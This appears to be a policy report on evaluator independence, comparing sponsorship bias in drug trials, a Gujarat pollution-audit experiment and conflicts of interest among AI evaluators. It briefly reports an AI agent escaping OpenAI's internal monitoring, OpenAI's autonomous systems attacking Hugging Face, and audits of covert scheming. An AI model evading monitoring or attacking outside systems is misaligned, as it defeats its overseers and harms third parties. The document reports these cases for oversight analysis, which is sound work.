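The ratio of 1.27 does not isolate the effect of funding, because companies may fund trials of drugs that really are better. To address this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was involved. Most of this difference came from publication bias, since trials that went badly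 for the sponsor's drug were less likely to be published. Observable differences in trial design did not explain it.

Newer trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results favourable to the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both groups had industry money, so these figures don't show how industry-funded trials compare with independent ones. Highly cited trials are also probably more likely than most to have positive results.

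Industry sponsorship doesn't always inflate reported benefits. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, researchers without industry money reported larger benefits than those with it (*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*). A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want an accurate answer first. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, though the difference could be due to chance.

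### Why technology has no comparable estimate

Lundh and colleagues could separate sponsored from independent trials because most medical papers name their funders. In social media research, undisclosed ties would make the same comparison misleading. Suppose that 63.5 percent of papers with industry ties favour the companies, compared with 50 percent of independent papers, a ratio of 1.27. Of the 295 papers in the 2026 survey, about 236 disclosed no industry tie, but around 86 of those had one. Someone who relied on the disclosures would count those 86 as independent and get a ratio of about 1.16, missing roughly 40 percent of the difference.

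Medical trials also share outcome measures. Different teams testing an antidepressant can use the same depression scale, whereas researchers studying hate speech may disagree about what it is. It also isn't always clear which result favours a company. Finding a great deal of misinformation on a platform may embarrass its owner, or help it by shifting blame to the users.

Oostrom's method requires sponsored and independent tests of the same product, plus a record of unpublished tests. Regulators and public registries hold many of those records for drugs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that journals that publish technology research do not usually require registration, even for experiments on health and well-being. Outsiders also often lack the data to run matching independent tests of social media.

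AI models are more promising, since anyone can test the public version. Reuel and colleagues did not compare the models' results, so their survey cannot supply the estimate. But in 20 of their sources, a developer tested its own models alongside those of other developers. Repeating those tests independently would show whether models did better when their own developers ran the tests, although 20 sources would probably be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in medicine.

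## Whether changing who pays the evaluator changes the result

Most medical studies of sponsorship cannot isolate the effect of funding. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers avoided this problem by randomly selecting which factories would keep choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Auditors reported far more honestly on factories that had not hired them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

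Gujarat requires certain factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The factory normally picks and pays the auditor. In the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. The other 240 kept it.

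| Change | Why it might make reports more honest |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | A factory could not pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one |
| A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee | A factory could not reward a good result or withhold payment for a bad one |
| Independent staff re-measured a random sample of readings | An auditor who invented a reading might get caught |
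| From the second year, accurate auditors earned more | Careful measurement paid better than guessing |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a mixture of dust and soot. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where someone inventing a plausible number would put them. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported readings within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the independent measurements did. The reform cut that gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 points.

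Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down.

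The Gujarat experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed or prove that pooled funding works by itself. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other three changes, which gives only a hint about its effect. Re-measuring alone might have stopped auditors from inventing readings, even if factories still paid them. A central pool alone might have achieved little, because auditors who wanted to be hired again would still have had to please the factory.

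There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were submitting false readings, whereas most concerns about AI evaluators involve honest people making judgment calls. Gujarat's regulator had also set the limit for each pollutant, but an independent auditor who tests a chatbot against the developer's definition of harm may report the result truthfully and still miss most of the harm. Finally, a bad report in Gujarat could close a factory, while AI benchmarks often have no pass mark.

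The re-checks should carry over best, because they are cheap and work on a small sample. If an evaluator misreports ten of 50 tests, re-running five at random has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and re-running ten raises the chance to about 92 percent. This assumes that the second tester can recognise a wrong result, which is easier for a soot measurement than for a chatbot's reply to someone in distress.

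### What AI evaluators depend on

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68 percent were internal, with no outside evaluator. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped evaluate. Their money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some ties.

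An AI evaluator that refuses all payment from developers can still depend on them for access to unreleased models, and its staff may have worked for one or hope to. Evaluators also sell other services. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, lists Google among the large AI companies it works with. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) discloses that Google supported its report on how outsiders should get access to advanced models. Neither tie shows that the work is biased.

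Charitable money can also come from the developers. The Next Web, in an article on the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that it makes little difference whether donations come from founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets, because "the source is the same handful of companies." This overstates the problem somewhat, because a founder who gives away shares no longer profits from them. But if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still depends on the company's value, and its grants to evaluators may too.

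### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI. One member, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Evaluators can publish its accompanying checklist with their results to show readers the conditions they worked under.

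Several of its clauses concern independence. Joe Bak-Coleman, first author on the article about industry influence in technology research, quotes and criticises them in a December blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

| Clause | What it asks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
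| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed relevant potential conflicts of interest | Which ties count as relevant, unless the checklist names them |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed equity stakes, including a competitor's | Whether a large stake should rule the evaluator out |
| 2.4(5) | Whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

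A conscientious evaluator could read clause 2.4 broadly and disclose a job offer or a sister's shares. But people overlook their own conflicts, which is why medical journals ask specific questions. Bak-Coleman complains that no question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch either tie. Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard cites 39 works, nearly all on AI and about a third by the Forum's own members, and leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

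### Objections to the standard

The December post gives four examples meant to show the gaps in practice, the first of which involves the evaluation group METR. One of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company. The checklist answer about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate because the evaluator did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own assessment, so METR had disclosed the conflict although the checklist didn't cover it. METR still let the evaluator take part, which some medical bodies would restrict. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, for example, let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

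In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and whom OpenAI credits in its GPT-4o report, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included GPT-4o. In a third, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, that report's checklist does not mention the former job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, so its rules would probably have required disclosure. Past work for a company does not show whether an evaluator favors or opposes it, since a former employee may be loyal to the company or may have left because of its safety record.

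The fourth example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* confirms that Goodfire is one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. Goodfire may also have had a tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the offer down, according to press reports cited in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Nobody knows how strong each of these opposite conflicts is, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out.

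An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), looked more broadly at the Forum's members, mapping their links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of AI safety research. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The second post adds that AEF-1 does not require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

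The map shows that these people and organisations are connected, but not that the connections changed any finding. Bak-Coleman also built it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors. The post's main concern is whether the public can reasonably trust such evaluators, which Bak-Coleman judges by a test from METR's own policy. Under that policy, staff are supposed to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman wants to apply this test, which METR uses for individual staff, to the whole field's funding.

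People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, and their reply prompted the second. The Forum had already conceded that the standard was incomplete. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls AEF-1 one example of the necessary rules and says that "far more work will be necessary". The letter is also stricter than the standard about competitors. It says no evaluation organisation should be owned or governed by leading AI companies, or have other significant business with them, which would rule out such ties to a rival as well as to the company under evaluation.

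People who have trained large models know where to look for problems, which is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked in the industry. Disclosure doesn't exclude anyone. Adding "or within the past four years" to one checklist question would have covered two of the four examples, and asking about job offers would have covered a third.

### Critical findings despite dependence

Evaluators sometimes publish findings that a developer would not welcome, even when they need its permission. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers work for METR, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because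 the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to its comments, mostly to the wording, and did not alter any conclusion.

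METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In October, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research reported several ways for an AI agent to escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also reported that when they started their work, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) runs. It now monitors those of its most capable models.

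These cases show that dependence does not always silence an evaluator, but they are a selected sample, because the public might never have learned of a review that a developer vetoed. Both reviews of Anthropic also accepted its main conclusion, so they don't show what would happen if an evaluator judged a company's models too dangerous to use. The terms improved for the second review, in which Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

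### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators in their businesses, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to set up a programme to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

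The AI Evaluator Forum letter appeared within a week, with more than 100 signatories. It set five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations and let them disagree in public. They should allow evaluators to publish their methods and results, apart from short-term redactions for reasons such as privacy and security. They should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue after them. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

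Four days after the letter, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because publishing them early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's tests are poorly designed, since nobody could exploit that in the meantime. OpenAI also named the four areas it wanted assessors to examine, which gives it influence over how the problem is framed.

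In November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
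| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI pays for computing but not for the evaluators' work. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if those are the worst results, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused and to describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

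The pilot thus removes most of Transluce's financial dependence on OpenAI, but Transluce still depends on the company for access, and that dependence may even grow. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on OpenAI while also wanting better access from the company. Publishing the terms helps readers judge this conflict, and the planned follow-up could also benefit the public, because six weeks is very short.

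Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

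Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Internal messages revealed Meta's reasons for choosing certain measures, so lacking access to them seriously limits anyone trying to find out why a company designed a test as it did. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

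Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four organisations good choices, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In the same post, Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's findings will mainly help OpenAI improve its models. This work can make a product safer without giving outsiders an independent measure of its safety. OpenAI's announcement lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, and a long enough cooling-off period would address the worry about evaluators who hope to work at OpenAI.

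### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law for social media. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including assessing and reducing risks such as harm to minors or elections. The company must publish the audit report and respond to any recommendations.

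The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The Act limits this relationship by prohibiting fees that depend on the result, excluding firms that sold the platform related services in the previous year, and stopping a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But an auditor that could win ten annual contracts still has a strong reason to avoid upsetting the client. The Act has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment, though the European Commission can investigate a platform itself and doesn't have to accept the auditor's conclusions.

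Another difficulty is that the platform writes the risk assessment that the auditor reviews. A platform could measure the risk to teenagers by the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, a measure Meta uses in its enforcement reports, instead of asking teenagers what happened to them. The auditor can object to that choice, but only after the platform has made it.

Under Article 40, researchers can apply for non-public data to study risks to the EU, and a national regulator decides who qualifies. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information, but it has to propose an alternative.

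Article 40 would have made a difference in the US election study, where Meta could refuse the academics' requests on its own. Under Article 40, a platform has to justify its objection to a regulator. Researchers still need to know what to ask for, and a platform knows far more about its own records than they do. A right to existing data also doesn't allow them to run experiments on the feed.

Enforcement cases suggest that platforms do not always cooperate even with the simpler rules on public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

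### Comparing the remedies

The proposals for reform mostly tackle different kinds of dependence. The table below compares them on the assumption that each one works as intended.

| Remedy | Dependence on company money | Company's choice of evaluator | Company's control of data or access | Hope of future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible if the rules ask |
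| Pooled funding | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Random assignment | Unchanged | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Legal right to data | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Government testing | Removed | Removed | Removed only with legal powers | Unchanged |
| Independent surveys | Removed | Removed | Removed | Unchanged |
| Industry standards body | Unchanged | Reduced if it accredits evaluators | Unchanged | Reduced if it sets waiting periods |

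Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to combine with others, but it does not change the incentives. It also depends on people complying, and nearly three in five of the social media papers with industry ties did not disclose them.

Tech Policy Press published a plan for leading AI companies to pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, bringing in the first members. Suppose four developers each pay $10 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a quarter of its income, whereas an evaluator that the company paid directly might lose all of its income. But all four would benefit from tests that make AI look safe, and pooling does little about that shared interest. The Forum's role in launching the fund makes this worse, unless outsiders decide how to spend the money.

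*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the nearest AI equivalent to the Gujarat reform, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors neutrally. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor. However, the fee scheme is voluntary, and developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. Factories in Gujarat could not opt out because the law already required the audits. The clearinghouse would also need to re-test a sample of results, the part of the Gujarat reform that may have mattered most.

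Assigning an auditor doesn't help much if the developer controls what the auditor can see. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules specify that this includes the model's weights (its parameters), the computers that run it and every level of access the developer's own staff have. On paper, that goes well beyond what OpenAI has given its embedded assessors. But the power belongs to the Commission and does not give academics or campaign groups a right to test what they like.

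Governments can also do the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the European Union, works on shared methods. Government testers do not need a developer's money, but they may have other reasons to want good results. The network says it wants to "support confident adoption" of AI, and a government that hopes for economic growth from AI may not welcome a test that frightens the public. The Federation of American Scientists favours private auditors under public supervision, partly because it argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US federal agencies less independent of politicians.

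Independent surveys avoid nearly every tie in the table. They work well for measuring harms that people notice, such as bullying, but they can't detect a chatbot's ability to help someone make a weapon.

A standards body can set the same definitions and rules for everyone in advance, so that a company can't see its results and then choose the measure that suits it. Its value depends on who runs it. Developers helped write AILuminate, and evaluators wrote AEF-1, so each group has had a say in the rules for judging its own work. Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1 suggests that such a body should include people from outside the field, particularly those who have worked on conflicts of interest in medicine.

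Pressure for compulsory audits is growing. California and dozens of countries want them, according to Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, for instance by overlooking the harms that affect people most.

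A compulsory system could also test whether evaluators' independence changes results in AI. For a random sample of models, a regulator could have two evaluators run the same tests with the same access, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by lot. If the evaluators chosen by developers reported consistently better results, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much that choice matters. The regulator could also randomize whether the developer or a common fund paid, which would separate the effect of payment from the effect of selection, two of the changes that Gujarat made together.
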